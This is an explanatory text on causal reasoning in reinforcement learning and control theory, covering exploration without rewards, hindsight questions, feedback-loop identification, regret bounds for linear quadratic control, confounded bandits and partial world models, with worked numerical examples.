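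Treating every record as a separate situation would make the task infeasible. With two possible actions and two possible observations at each step, ten steps can produce more than a million different records. Robins notes that a patient who may or may not take a drug on each of 300 days has $2^{300}$ possible treatment histories, so no two patients are likely to share one.

The agent therefore has to pool records that are alike in every way that matters for the future. This is simplest in a *Markov decision process*, where the agent sees the whole state and the next state depends only on the present state and action. The agent can then combine every occasion when it took the same action in the same state. An agent that sees less than the whole state needs some other summary of its record, and leaving something relevant out of that summary can bring back the error at the two-press door.

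### A lock with ten choices

Reaching a situation 738 times can take many more than 738 attempts. For example, a lock might require ten correct left-or-right choices in a row and reset after the first mistake. An agent that chooses at random will reach the end once in $2^{10}$ = 1,024 attempts on average. With 20 choices, it will get there about once in a million attempts.

Every choice at every position has some chance of occurring, so positivity holds, and unlimited random attempts would reveal how the whole lock works. But the agent would need about 756,000 attempts on average to see the last correct choice of the ten-choice lock 738 times. For the 20-choice lock, it would need about 774 million.

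An agent that uses what it has already learned does much better. It tries left at the first position, and if the lock resets, it goes right on the next attempt. It then repeats the correct first choice to reach the second position and does the same there and at each later position. If the lock always behaves the same way, the agent makes at most one mistake at each position, so it opens the ten-choice lock within 11 attempts and the 20-choice lock within 21.

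This shortcut works only if the agent can see which position it has reached. If the agent couldn't observe its progress until the lock opened, it would have to try one combination after another, which would take about 512 attempts on average for ten binary choices.

Real learning methods can have the same trouble as the random agent. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2020) observed that nearly all standard algorithms then in practical use relied on simple randomization or variants of it. *The Horizon Threshold in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reward-Free Exploration* (2026) describes an environment where A3C, a method that runs several copies of an agent in parallel, needs about $2^H$ rounds of learning before it receives any reward, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode. The paper's directed method learns how the environment works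 in $H$ rounds, but it needs many agents exploring at once.

### Exploring without a reward

Jin and colleagues designed an algorithm that explores any Markov decision process with a finite list of states and actions, without knowing what the agent will later have to achieve. It works as follows:

1. Choose a target state and a step in the episode. Invent a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step, and 0 for everything else.
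2. Use an existing learning algorithm to pursue the invented reward for a fixed number of episodes, and keep the policies that it tries. Change each of them so that it acts at random once it reaches the target.
3. Do this for every state and step, and put all the policies into one pool.
4. For each of many further episodes, draw a policy from the pool at random, follow it and record what happens.
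5. Estimate the transition model by counting. When someone supplies a real reward, use the model to compute a good policy for it, without any more exploration.

The agent learns from the invented rewards to reach distant states on purpose, as it does at the lock by remembering the correct choices. Let $S$ be the number of states and $A$ the number of actions. Jin and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the pooled policies try every action in every state that is not too hard to reach, at least $1/(2SAH)$ times as often as any policy could. A 20-choice lock has 22 states, counting "failed" and "open", so this guarantees at least one trial of each choice at the last position per 1,760 episodes on average. Acting at random gives about one per million episodes.

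Some states are so hard to reach that no algorithm could study them properly. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, even the best policy reaches a certain state only once in a million episodes. Their algorithm can neglect such states because it assumes that the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, so a state the agent almost never enters hardly affects its average reward. The algorithm couldn't safely neglect that state if entering it subtracted 10 million points, because a one-in-a-million chance of that would still lower the average reward by 10 points per episode.

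The number of exploratory episodes that Jin and colleagues need is at most proportional to

$$\frac{H^5 S^2 A}{\varepsilon^2}$$

apart from logarithmic factors and a term that matters less as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. Here $\varepsilon$ is the average reward per episode that the final policy may lose compared with the best possible one. It is not the error in each transition probability, which can remain large in places that the agent rarely visits.

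Later work reduced $H^5$ to $H^3$, which is 400 times smaller for episodes of 20 steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, credit this rate to Ménard and colleagues (2021). Ridel and Cohen also prove that if the transition probabilities may change from one step to the next, no algorithm can improve on the rate by more than constant and logarithmic factors. This settles the worst case for environments with finitely many visible states.

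The bound can still be very large, and for an easy environment like the lock it is far larger than necessary, but it grows slowly. Increasing the number of choices from 20 to 40 multiplies $H^3S^2$ by about 30, while the chance of opening the lock at random falls from one in a million to one in a trillion.

Part of the sample requirement comes from preparing for every possible reward. *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that if only a moderate number of fixed rewards matter, the requirement falls by a factor of $S$. But an agent that may face many different tasks can benefit from collecting the full set of samples once. *World Action Planner* (2026) relies on Jin and colleagues' theorem because the guarantee covers any number of tasks at once.

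### Different mechanisms, same observations

Even a perfect transition model may not reveal the hidden process that produces the results. For example, a box with a button and a lamp that lights on half of all presses might toss a coin at each press, or it might follow an endless list of random results stored at the factory. No sequence of presses could tell these apart, because after any record of past results, both give the same probabilities for the next one. Nayebi makes the general point that when an agent sees only part of the state, different hidden processes can produce identical observable behaviour.

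The difference doesn't matter for deciding whether to press the button. It would matter to someone who planned to open the box and read the list. Reading the list would be a new kind of observation, and the transition model the agent learned by pressing covers only the actions and observations it had.

### What would have happened instead?

Schulte and Poupart distinguish two questions that a hockey player might ask after passing the puck. One is "What if I had taken a shot?" The player can answer it with the transition model, because the answer depends only on how likely a shot was to succeed in that situation. The other is "I failed to score. What if I had taken a shot?" To answer this *hindsight question*, the player must use the failure as evidence about the details of that moment, such as where the goalie was leaning, and then work out how a shot would have turned out with the same details.

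Experiments may be unable to answer hindsight questions however many trials they include. Suppose a drug trial finds that half of the patients recover with the drug and half recover without it. At least two models fit these results:

| | Half of the patients | The other half | Recover with drug | Recover without drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model 1** | recover either way | never recover | 50% | 50% |
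| **Model 2** | recover only with the drug | recover only without it | 50% | 50% |

If nothing visible separates the two halves, a trial of any size will give the same results under both models. But if a patient takes the drug and does not recover, then under Model 1 that patient certainly would not have recovered without it, while under Model 2 the patient certainly would have.

These are the two extremes of a family of models that *Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem* (2022) describes for causes and effects with two possible values. All the models predict the same experimental results, but they differ in the share of people whose outcomes would have been different under the other treatment, which in this example can be anything from none to all.

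Nayebi proves that this limit applies to agents in general. Even knowing exactly what every action does in every state is usually not enough to answer hindsight questions. An exception is an environment where the state and action completely determine what happens next.

The limit also depends on being unable to try again under the same conditions. Suppose patients stayed the same type and a doctor could observe each one twice, first with the drug and then without it. A patient who failed to recover with the drug would recover without it under Model 2 but not under Model 1, so the doctor could tell from the second result which model was right. Similarly, an agent in a simulator could restore a saved state, including the random numbers the simulator was about to use, and take the other action. An agent in the physical world usually can't do this.

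The two models lead to the same choice of treatment for the next patient. The difference matters when someone asks whether the drug harmed a particular patient, or whether a different action would have prevented a particular accident. People often answer these questions by adding assumptions, and the answer depends on which assumptions they add.

In *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025) illustrate this with a three-state process. After seeing one transition, they ask how likely a certain result would have been if the process had started from a different state. Under the transition model, the result has a probability of 0.6 from that state. Without further assumptions, its probability in hindsight, which takes the observed transition into account, could be anything from 0 to 1. A popular causal model called Gumbel-max gives 0.65.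 Lally and colleagues consider that increase unreasonable, because the result had also been possible in the transition they saw and had not occurred. They therefore assume that a result which could have happened but didn't should not become more likely in hindsight. With a second assumption, about when a different action may change the outcome, the hindsight probability is exactly 0.6.

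## Does the agent have to act at random?

The learner at the two-press door and the hypothetical self-driving car both chose their actions by tossing a coin. This stopped the light and the ice from influencing the choice, and it made the choices vary, so there were different actions to compare.

An agent with a full record of what its choices were based on does not have to act at random to separate the effects of its actions from the effects of whatever prompted them. It can compare occasions on which the record was the same but its actions differed. If it always responds to the same record with the same action, it cannot make this comparison. Something has to make its actions vary, though this need not be chance.

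### A controller that hides what it controls

Consider a hypothetical chemical reactor. Let $x$ be the number of degrees by which it is above its target temperature, and $u$ the amount of heating, with negative values for cooling. One minute later, the deviation from the target is

$$x' = ax + bu + \text{noise}$$

Here $a$ is the share of the deviation that would remain if nobody intervened, $b$ is the effect of one unit of heating, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 degree. A controller reads the temperature every minute and sets $u = -0.7x$, so it cools harder when the reactor is hotter. Engineers call the 0.7 the controller's *gain*.

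Substituting the controller's rule into the equation gives $x' = (a - 0.7b)x + \text{noise}$. If $a$ is 1.2 and $b$ is 1, the number in brackets is 0.5. If $a$ is 0.85 and $b$ is 0.5, it is also 0.5. Both reactors produce temperature records with exactly the same probabilities, so no amount of data can separate them. They would behave very differently under another controller, as would a third reactor whose heater has no effect at all:

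| $a$ | $b$ | Share of deviation left, gain 0.7 | Gain 0.4 | Controller off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With the controller off, deviations in the first reactor grow by 20% a minute, while in the other two they die away.

The problem is a lack of positivity, because the controller only ever takes one action at each temperature. There is no confounding, since the controller responds only to the temperature, which is in the record. Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976), in *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop*, work through the same algebra and point out that knowing the gain does not help. Knowing $a$ or $b$ from another source would help, since the other could then be calculated from the 0.5.

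A careless analysis can produce a wrong answer, which is worse than leaving the question open. Someone who correlated the reactor's temperature with its cooling would find that each unit of cooling goes with 1.43 degrees of excess heat, and might conclude that cooling heats the reactor. But 1.43 is 1 divided by 0.7, the inverse of the controller's response to excess heat, and not the effect of cooling on temperature. Gustavsson and colleagues describe this error in methods that ignore which variable responds to which.

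### Changing the rule or adding noise

One solution is to run the reactor for a while with a gain of 0.4. If the share of the deviation that remains each minute rises from 0.5 to 0.8, then $a - 0.7b = 0.5$ and $a - 0.4b = 0.8$. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives $0.3b = 0.3$, so $b$ is 1 and $a$ is 1.2. The operator can make the switch at a fixed time, without any randomness.

Another solution is to keep the gain at 0.7 and add a small random number to each command. The controller records the number, and the next temperature reflects its effect. If the added numbers have standard deviation $s$, the typical error in the estimate of $b$ after $n$ minutes is about $1/(s\sqrt{n})$. The added numbers also disturb the temperature, raising the variance of $x$ by a fraction $s^2$ for the first reactor.

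Over 10,000 minutes, or about a week, adding input with a standard deviation of 0.1 lets the agent estimate $b$ to within about 0.1, which is enough to tell a $b$ of 1 from a $b$ of 0.5. It also raises the variance by 1%. A standard deviation of 0.5 makes the estimate five times as precise, to within about 0.02, but raises the variance by 25%.

Spending half the week at each gain would let the operator estimate $b$ to within about 0.05, but it would raise the average variance by about 54%, because the variance more than doubles under the weaker control. Adding noise is therefore the better trade-off here. Switching to a gain of 1 would have made this reactor steadier, but the operator could not have known that in advance. If $b$ had been negative, a stronger response would have made the reactor less steady.

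Randomness also helps when the record is incomplete. Suppose the operator uses a gain of 0.7 by day and 0.4 by night, and the reactor loses heat faster at night. The estimate of $b$ then mixes the effect of the gain with the effect of the heat loss. Drawing the gain for each hour at random would prevent this, for the same reason that Fisher shuffled his cards. A fixed schedule is good enough only if no unrecorded factor that affects the reactor follows the same schedule.

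### Dual control

In 1960, the control theorist Feldbaum described the conflict between steering a system and learning about it, under the name *dual control*. The input that steers the system best may not be the one that reveals the most about it. Ziemann and Sandberg (2022), in *Regret Lower Bounds for Learning Linear Quadratic Gaussian Systems*, equate Feldbaum's idea with what reinforcement learning researchers now call the exploration-exploitation trade-off.

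Engineers also had a simpler approach called *certainty equivalence*, which Ziemann and Sandberg trace to work by Simon in 1956. The controller estimates how the system works and then acts as if the estimate were correct. It takes no actions just to learn, and relies on ordinary operation to correct its mistakes. Åström and Wittenmark's self-tuning regulator of 1973 is an early example.

In factories, safety or production often ruled out disconnecting a controller to run an experiment, so it mattered in practice whether ordinary operation could reveal cause and effect. Ljung, Gustavsson and Söderström (1974) showed in *Identification of linear, multivariable systems operating under linear feedback control* that engineers can always identify as much about a system with feedback in place as without it, by switching between different linear controllers. The number of controllers they need depends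 only on how many inputs and outputs the system has.

Two years later, Gustavsson and colleagues added that feedback does not necessarily make estimates less accurate, and that the best experiment may include it. They also warned that an engineer who uses a single fixed linear controller cannot always tell from the data whether they were sufficient. The engineer may need to know beforehand how complicated the system is, for example how many past temperatures affect the next one.

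### Why the cost grows with the square root of time

*Regret* is the reward an agent loses over a period compared with acting optimally from the start. In control problems, regret is usually the extra cost. For the reactor, the cost at each step might be a weighted sum of the squared deviation and the squared input. Researchers call this problem the *linear quadratic regulator* because its dynamics are linear and its cost is quadratic.

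Small errors in the agent's estimates of $a$ and $b$ do little harm in this problem. They make the gain slightly wrong, and the resulting loss grows with the square of the error, so halving the error cuts the loss to a quarter. Added noise also adds a loss proportional to its variance. The agent has to decide how quickly to reduce the noise as it learns.

As a simplified illustration, suppose each unit of noise variance costs 1 per step, and so does each unit of squared error in $b$. Suppose also that only the added noise reveals $b$, so that the squared error equals 1 divided by all the noise variance used so far. Over 10,000 steps, three schedules give these totals:

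| Noise variance at step $t$ | Cost of noise | Cost of remaining error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1$ | 10,000 | 10 | about 10,000 |
| $1/\sqrt{t}$ | 200 | 100 | about 300 |
| $1/t$ | 10 | 1,200 | about 1,200 |

With the middle schedule, both losses grow in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of steps, so the average loss per step keeps falling. After a million steps, the total loss is about 3,000.

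*Rate-matching the regret lower-bound in the linear quadratic regulator with unknown dynamics* (Wang and Janson, 2022) analyses an algorithm that, at each step, re-estimates the system, computes the best controller for that estimate, and adds noise with variance proportional to $1/\sqrt{t}$. The paper proves that the algorithm's regret grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$ and that its errors in estimating the system shrink as $T^{-1/4}$. Earlier guarantees for such algorithms included extra logarithmic factors.

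No other schedule can beat this rate when ordinary operation does not reveal $b$. Ziemann and Sandberg show that the information in any policy's data exceeds that in the optimal policy's data by at most an amount proportional to the policy's regret. If the optimal policy reveals nothing about $b$, an agent with total regret $R$ can have gained at most about $R$ units of information about $b$. Its squared error is then at least about $1/R$, which adds at least about $T/R$ to the regret over the whole run. So $R$ must be at least about $T/R$, and therefore at least about $\sqrt{T}$.

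### When ordinary operation teaches enough

If the data from ordinary operation reveal $b$, the squared error after $t$ steps is about $1/t$ without any added noise. The total loss is then about 10 over 10,000 steps and 14 over a million, because the sum of $1/t$ grows like the logarithm of the number of steps, $T$.

This is possible when the agent already knows part of the answer. Cassel, Cohen and Koren (2020) prove in *Logarithmic Regret for Learning Linear Quadratic Regulators Efficiently* that regret need only grow as $\log^2 T$ if the agent knows the effect of its inputs and has to learn only how the system behaves without them. Random disturbances then provide the variation the agent needs to learn this. In the reactor, an operator who knows that $b$ is 1 can work out $a$ by watching how the temperature recovers from disturbances.

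If the agent knows $a$ but not $b$, it can achieve the same rate as long as the optimal controller makes real use of every input. Cassel and colleagues prove that without this condition, a rate of $\sqrt{T}$ is unavoidable in the worst case. An agent that should barely use an input gets almost no data about its effect.

An agent that knows neither $a$ nor $b$ can get stuck. Suppose a different system has $a = 0.6$ and $b = 1$, and the cost at each step is $0.82x^2 + u^2$. The best gain is 0.3, which leaves $0.6 - 0.3 = 0.3$ of each deviation. The same gain would also leave $0.9 - 2 \times 0.3 = 0.3$ in a system with $a = 0.9$ and $b = 2$, but the best gain for that system is about 0.36. If a certainty-equivalent agent is controlling the second system but believes it is controlling the first, it will use a gain of 0.3 and see exactly what it predicted. It will never discover its mistake, and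 its cost per step will stay about 2% higher than necessary.

These figures extend an example in *Controller Identifiability* (Liu, 2026), which examines when such hidden differences matter. Liu calls a change to the system *invisible* if it would not affect the data collected under the optimal controller. *Controller identifiability* holds if no small invisible change would alter the optimal gain, apart from effects that vanish faster than the change itself. The agent then needs to identify only the part of the system that determines how to control it.

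Another change in Liu's example is invisible but harmless. The input also affects a second variable, whose next value is $s(0.3x + u)$ plus noise, where $s$ is unknown. When $u = -0.3x$, the term in parentheses is zero, so $s$ has no visible effect. Any other input would disturb the second variable without any benefit, so the optimal gain is the same whatever $s$ is, and the agent never needs to learn $s$.

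Liu considers an agent that starts with a rough model and has to do well on every system close to that model. The range of systems that count as close shrinks as the run length $T$ grows. The lowest achievable worst-case regret grows as $\log T$ if controller identifiability holds, and as $\sqrt{T}$ if it fails. If small changes to the model barely affect the optimal gain, regret stays below a fixed limit.

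Liu's results assume a penalty on every input. *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR* (Vignola, Zeilinger and Lee, 2026) shows that removing this penalty can make learning easier. If the reactor's operator cares only about a steady temperature and there is no penalty on heating, the best gain is $a/b$, which cancels each deviation completely. For the first reactor, this gain is 1.2. While using it, the agent cannot tell $a = 1.2$ and $b = 1$ from $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.5$, but the best gain is 1.2 in both cases.

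An agent using certainty equivalence can also correct its own mistake here. Suppose it has data only from a gain of 0.7 and wrongly settles on $a = 0.85$ and $b = 0.5$. It will switch to a gain of 1.7 and expect deviations to vanish within a minute. Instead, half of each deviation returns with the opposite sign, because $1.2 - 1.7 = -0.5$. By acting on the wrong model, the agent has collected data from a second gain, and data from both gains are enough to determine $a$ and $b$.

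Vignola and colleagues prove that whenever controller identifiability holds, a certainty-equivalent agent can achieve expected regret of at most a constant times $\log^2 T$. It adds random input only during a warm-up whose length grows as $\log T$. The constant in the regret bound becomes very large for systems close to one where identifiability fails. For a family that includes such systems, they prove that worst-case regret grows as $\sqrt{T}$ even when inputs are free. This lower bound rises above zero only after about 44 million steps, so it describes growth over very long runs.

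Vignola and colleagues apply the theory in simulations of balancing a pole on a moving cart, where the agent does not know how strongly its commands push the cart. An agent that knows the pole's length also knows the ratio between a push's effect on the cart's speed and its effect on the pole's rotation, which is enough for controller identifiability. Over 700,000 steps, this agent's regret was consistent with the logarithmic bound. Regret grew visibly faster for an agent that had to estimate the two effects separately.

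These guarantees for learning agents rely on an initial controller, supplied by the designers, that already keeps the system stable. Regret adds up ordinary running costs, so its slow growth is little evidence about irreversible losses.

### What random play threw away at the casino

So far, randomness has cost the agent some performance and given it information in return. It can also discard information. The gambler whose drunkenness affects their bets comes from Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (2015), who imagine a casino with two slot machines. Half of the gamblers are drunk, and the machines' lights blink half of the time. Together, these facts determine which machine a gambler is inclined to play, although the gamblers don't know it. The casino does know, and has fitted sensors so that the machines can adjust their payouts:

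| Gambler | Lights | Inclined to play | Wins if they follow the inclination | Wins if they go against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | steady | Machine 1 | 10% | 50% |
| Sober | blinking | Machine 2 | 10% | 50% |
| Drunk | steady | Machine 2 | 20% | 40% |
| Drunk | blinking | Machine 1 | 20% | 40% |
| **Average** | | | **15%** | **45%** |

The law requires a win rate of at least 30%. A state inspector assigns gamblers from the floor to machines at random. Half end up on the machine they would have chosen and half on the other one, so they win 30% of the time on both machines. The casino passes, even though gamblers who choose their own machines win 15% of the time.

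The inspector's trial correctly measures the effect of assigning a machine to a gambler about whom nothing else is known, and by that measure the machines are equally good. A standard learning algorithm that compares the two machines finds the same tie. Yet gamblers could win 45% of the time by playing whichever machine they did *not* feel like playing. Random assignment stopped drunkenness and the lights from influencing which machine was played, as intended. But the inspector did not record which machine each gambler felt like playing, and that inclination contained information about the gambler's situation.

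Bareinboim and colleagues propose *intention-specific randomisation*. The experimenter interrupts each gambler just before they play, records which machine they were about to choose, and then assigns them a machine at random. The experimenter analyses the results separately for each intended machine, and doesn't need to know about the drunkenness or the lights. Among gamblers who were about to play Machine 1, those assigned to it win 15% of the time and those assigned to Machine 2 win 45%. The percentages are reversed for gamblers who were about to play Machine 2.

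These comparisons ask how a gambler who was going to play one machine would have done on the other, so they resemble the hindsight questions that experiments often cannot answer. An experiment can answer these because it uses only the gambler's intention, not the outcome of the play, and the intention is known while there is still time to try the other machine.

Forney, Pearl and Bareinboim (2017), in *Counterfactual Data-Fusion for Online Reinforcement Learners*, prove that the method works for any number of actions. They also show how its results relate to those of ordinary randomisation. If $Y_x$ is the result of playing machine $x$, then

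$$E[Y_x] = \sum_i P(\text{intends } i) \times E[Y_x \mid \text{intends } i]$$

The inspector's figure is therefore an average over intentions. With two machines, a gambler who had watched the floor and read the inspector's report could work out, without placing a bet, how often gamblers with each intention would win on each machine. Half of the gamblers intend to play Machine 1 and win 15% of the time when they do. If the inspector's figure for that machine is 30%, the other half, who intend to play Machine 2, must win 45% of the time on Machine 1, because $0.5 \times 0.15 + 0.5 \times 0.45 = 0.30$.

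With more machines, there are too many unknowns to find the best machine for each intention from average win rates alone. In Forney and colleagues' four-machine casino, gamblers win 20% of the time on the machine they intend to play and 40% under random assignment. For each intention, the other three machines pay out 30%, 50% and 60% of the time, in an order that depends on the intention. The two averages show that following one's inclination is a mistake, but the agent needs separate trials for each intention to find the machine that pays out 60% of the time.

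Bareinboim and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of 1,000 plays each at the two-machine casino. They used Thompson sampling, a method that keeps a range of plausible win rates for each machine, draws one rate from each range at random, and plays the machine with the higher draw. Without using intentions, the method had an average regret of about 150 wins, the difference between winning 30% and 45% of 1,000 plays. With separate win rates learned for each intention, the regret fell to about 11 wins. A version that also started with the observed 15% rates, and favoured whichever machine currently looked better, had a regret of about 1 win.

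The method depends on recording the intention that the agent would really have acted on, and a gambler who expects to be interrupted may form a different one. If a program's choices depend only on its record and private randomness, its intention adds no information about the environment beyond what is in the record. The intention becomes useful when the decision depends partly on something the learner cannot observe, such as a physician's gut feeling about a patient. Researchers could test whether that feeling was worth following by recording the physician's intended prescription before randomising the treatment.

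### Averages that depend on earlier luck

Even without confounding, giving up on an action after bad luck biases an agent's average downwards. Suppose each play of a machine has a 50% chance of winning, and an agent plays once, then plays again only if it won. Half of these agents lose their only play and record an average of 0. The other half play twice and are equally likely to finish with one win or two, so their expected average is 0.75. Across all agents, the expected average is $(0 + 0.75)/2 = 0.375$, below the true rate of 0.5.

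Each play had a 50% chance of winning, so the individual plays don't cause the bias. If a thousand such agents pooled their plays and divided total wins by total plays, they would get about 0.5. For an agent that keeps trying every action, the bias shrinks as it collects more data. The bias can still matter in a short run, or when someone compares an action the agent tried often with one it soon stopped trying.

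The agent can remove the bias by acting partly at random and recording the probability with which it chose each action. Suppose it always plays the machine once, then plays again with probability 0.8 after a win and 0.2 after a loss. The expected ordinary average is 0.425, still below the true win rate of 0.5. To correct this, the agent divides each win by the recorded probability of that play, counts a skipped play as zero, and averages over both rounds. A second win counts as $1/0.8 = 1.25$ if it follows a first win and $1/0.2 = 5$ if it follows a loss. The larger weight makes up for the many runs in which the agent stopped after a loss, and the expected result is exactly 0.5.

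Epidemiologists use similar weights to analyse treatments that nobody assigned at random, but they have to estimate the probabilities, while an agent that chooses by random number can store them. With these weights, a single estimate can be far from the truth. An agent that loses and then wins gets an estimate of $(0 + 5)/2 = 2.5$ for a win rate that cannot exceed 1. If its probability of playing again after a loss were 0.01 instead of 0.2, the same results would give 50. If it never plays again after a loss, that probability is zero, and weighting cannot make up for the missing results.

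## Why can a model trained on the agent's own experience still be wrong?

An agent can keep its whole record, try every action many times, and still learn a misleading model. This happens when the model uses less information than the policy did. The learner at the two-press door made this mistake by forgetting its first press, but engineers often leave information out on purpose. For example, predicting every detailed image from a robot's camera is slow and mostly unnecessary, because few of the details matter for the robot's next action.

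Many agents plan with a *partial model*, which predicts the outcomes of actions without using everything the policy saw when it chose them. For example, MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays chess, Go and Atari video games, predicts how well a sequence of moves will turn out without predicting what the agent will see along the way. Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues (2020) show in *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* that partial models can be wrong even when trained on unlimited data from the agent's own experience.

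### Two bears in a forest

In one example, an agent can stay at home and earn 0.6 points, or visit a forest where it is equally likely to meet a teddy bear or a grizzly bear. It sees which bear it has met, then either hugs it or runs away. Hugging a teddy earns 1 point, hugging a grizzly loses half a point, and running away earns nothing. The best policy in the forest is to hug every teddy and run from every grizzly, which earns 0.5 points on average, so the agent should stay at home.

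Suppose the agent has acted correctly on 90% of its past visits, as in one of Rezende and colleagues' experiments. Per 100 visits, that works out as follows:

| | Teddy (50) | Grizzly (50) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hug** | 45 hugs, 45 points | 5 hugs, −2.5 points | 42.5 points from 50 hugs: 0.85 |
| **Run** | 5 escapes, 0 points | 45 escapes, 0 points | 0 |

A partial model that receives only the sequence of actions learns that visiting the forest and hugging earns 0.85. This is an accurate average of what happened, but it is the wrong number for planning. Because 0.85 is higher than 0.6, the agent goes to the forest. If it then hugs whatever it meets, it earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25 on average. If it looks at the bear first, it earns at most 0.5 on average.

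The model has learned the first of these two quantities, and the planner needs the second:

$$P(r \mid \text{visit}, \text{hug}) = \sum_{\text{bear}} P(\text{bear} \mid \text{visit}, \text{hug}) \times P(r \mid \text{bear}, \text{hug})$$

$$P(r \mid do(\text{visit}), do(\text{hug})) = \sum_{\text{bear}} P(\text{bear} \mid \text{visit}) \times P(r \mid \text{bear}, \text{hug})$$

They differ only in how they weight the kinds of bear. Teddies make up 90% of the bears the agent hugged but 50% of the bears in the forest. The kind of bear was an input to the policy but not to the model, so it is a confounder for the model.

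The error grows as the agent's behaviour improves. The model correctly predicts a reward of 0.25 for hugging if the agent acts at random, but it predicts 1 if the agent always acts correctly, which is twice the most any policy can earn in the forest. The prediction exceeds the 0.6 available at home once the agent acts correctly on more than about 73% of its visits.

Bad behaviour causes the opposite error. An agent that hugs every grizzly and runs from every teddy learns that hugging loses half a point. If it plans with that model, it will always run away and earn nothing, when it could have earned 0.5 by hugging teddies and running from grizzlies. Rezende and colleagues found the same pattern when they calculated the forecasts for 500 randomly generated policies.

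### Recording what the agent was about to do

One way to avoid the error is to collect data with a policy that ignores the bear. Rezende and colleagues reject this approach for complex environments, because an agent that ignores what it sees would have to collect an enormous amount of data before reaching the interesting situations.

Their remedy leaves the policy unchanged and gives the model one more piece of information. What the agent has seen can affect its action only through some intermediate quantity in its program. The designers choose such a quantity, record it, and train the model to use and predict it. It could be the agent's whole internal state, the probabilities the policy gives to each action, or the action the agent intends to take before a random number sometimes changes it.

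The intended action is the simplest choice, and it resembles the inclination that Bareinboim and colleagues recorded for each gambler at the casino. Suppose the 90% and 10% in the forest describe how often the agent *intends* to hug each kind of bear, and a random number occasionally makes it do the opposite. The model can then learn these averages:

| Intention | How often | Reward for hugging | Reward for running |
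|---|---|---|---|
| **Hug** | 50% | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.85 | 0 |
| **Run** | 50% | 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−0.5) = −0.35 | 0 |

To plan, the agent imagines entering the forest, draws a random intention using the learned probabilities, and then chooses an action in response. It must treat the intention as a chance event, like the bear, not as something it can pick. Always hugging is then worth 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × (−0.35) = 0.25, which is correct. Following the intention is worth 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425. Both are below 0.6, so the agent stays at home.

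This is the adjustment formula from the two-button door, with the agent's intention in place of the light. It also requires positivity. Without the occasional random change, the agent would never hug a bear it intended to run from, and the model would have no data from which to estimate the −0.35.

The model can evaluate only policies that respond to the intention and to other information the model has. It cannot represent the best forest policy, which earns 0.5, because that policy depends on seeing the bear directly. The unsigned notes *Causally Correct Partial Models* point out that the step from observations to intentions stays fixed in every simulation. The model therefore cannot predict how well an agent would do if it formed its intentions differently. Rezende and colleagues suggest improving the policy and then retraining the model on the new data.

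### From the forest to a maze

Rezende and colleagues first tested the remedy on the choice between forest and home. Their agent collected data by going to each place half the time and acting correctly on 90% of its forest visits. It then learned a new policy entirely inside its model. Over 50 runs, agents whose models left out the intention earned less than 0.6 on average but predicted more than 0.6. Agents whose models included it earned the full 0.6 and predicted it correctly.

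MuZero's search method did surprisingly well with the uncorrected model. The model also correctly predicts the value of entering the forest before any decision about hugging, because the agent had not yet seen a bear when it chose to enter. The search averages this correct value with the inflated values predicted for later steps, so the correct value loses its influence only after many simulated plans.

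The researchers trained all the models on data from the same policy in MiniPacman, a small version of the arcade game with randomly moving ghosts. The agent scored visibly lower when its model left out the intention, whichever of two search methods it used.

The last test used a three-dimensional maze where food appears at random on the left or the right. The researchers recorded the policy's action probabilities instead of a single intended action. When the corrected model simulated a walk through the maze, it produced food about half the time, as it should, while the uncorrected model produced food too often. Later in training, the policy became almost deterministic, and the corrected model also produced food too often. Rezende and colleagues say that continued random exploration would prevent this.

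### Predicting the bear as well

A model that predicts each observation from the whole record avoids the forest error. It first predicts the bear, giving each kind a 50% chance, and then predicts the reward for hugging that bear. Neither prediction depends on how often the agent hugged in the past, because the policy cancels out of both. Rezende and colleagues prove this for a perfectly trained model, which can also evaluate any policy, including one where the agent looks at the bear before acting.

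Such a model is slower, and irrelevant details make its simulations more variable. An ordinary partial model is also safe to use when actions completely determine what follows, or when simulating the same policy that produced the data. Its predictions can be wrong when the environment is random and the planner considers a new policy.

A model that predicts every observation can still be wrong if its data came from someone who saw more than the records contain, like the sighted person at the two-button door. For such data, *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2025) proposes a method that uses proxy variables, which are recorded quantities related to the missing information.

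### Lucky sequences of actions

An agent can make the forest error without any transition model. Many agents learn a *critic*, a function that estimates how much reward will follow an action. Some newer critics score a short sequence of actions at once, which speeds up learning on long tasks. *Decoupled Q-Chunking* (Li, Park and Levine, 2025) shows that such a critic cannot distinguish a sequence that works reliably from one that worked because whoever produced the data was reacting to good luck along the way. For the same reason, such a critic gives "visit, then hug" a high score.

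Li and colleagues measure the danger by comparing the distribution of later states that followed a sequence of actions in the data with the distribution that would follow if an agent took the same actions without looking. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any single event. In the forest example, the chance of a teddy is 90% in the data for "visit, then hug" and 50% for an agent that acts without looking, so $\varepsilon$ is 0.4.

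If $\varepsilon$ is small for every sequence in the data, and the data include what an optimal policy would do, a policy learned from the critic is close to optimal. If $\varepsilon$ is small only on average, the policy can lose almost half of the maximum possible reward, however small the average is. A rare sequence that appeared only after good luck barely affects the average, but an agent looking for the highest score will pick it.

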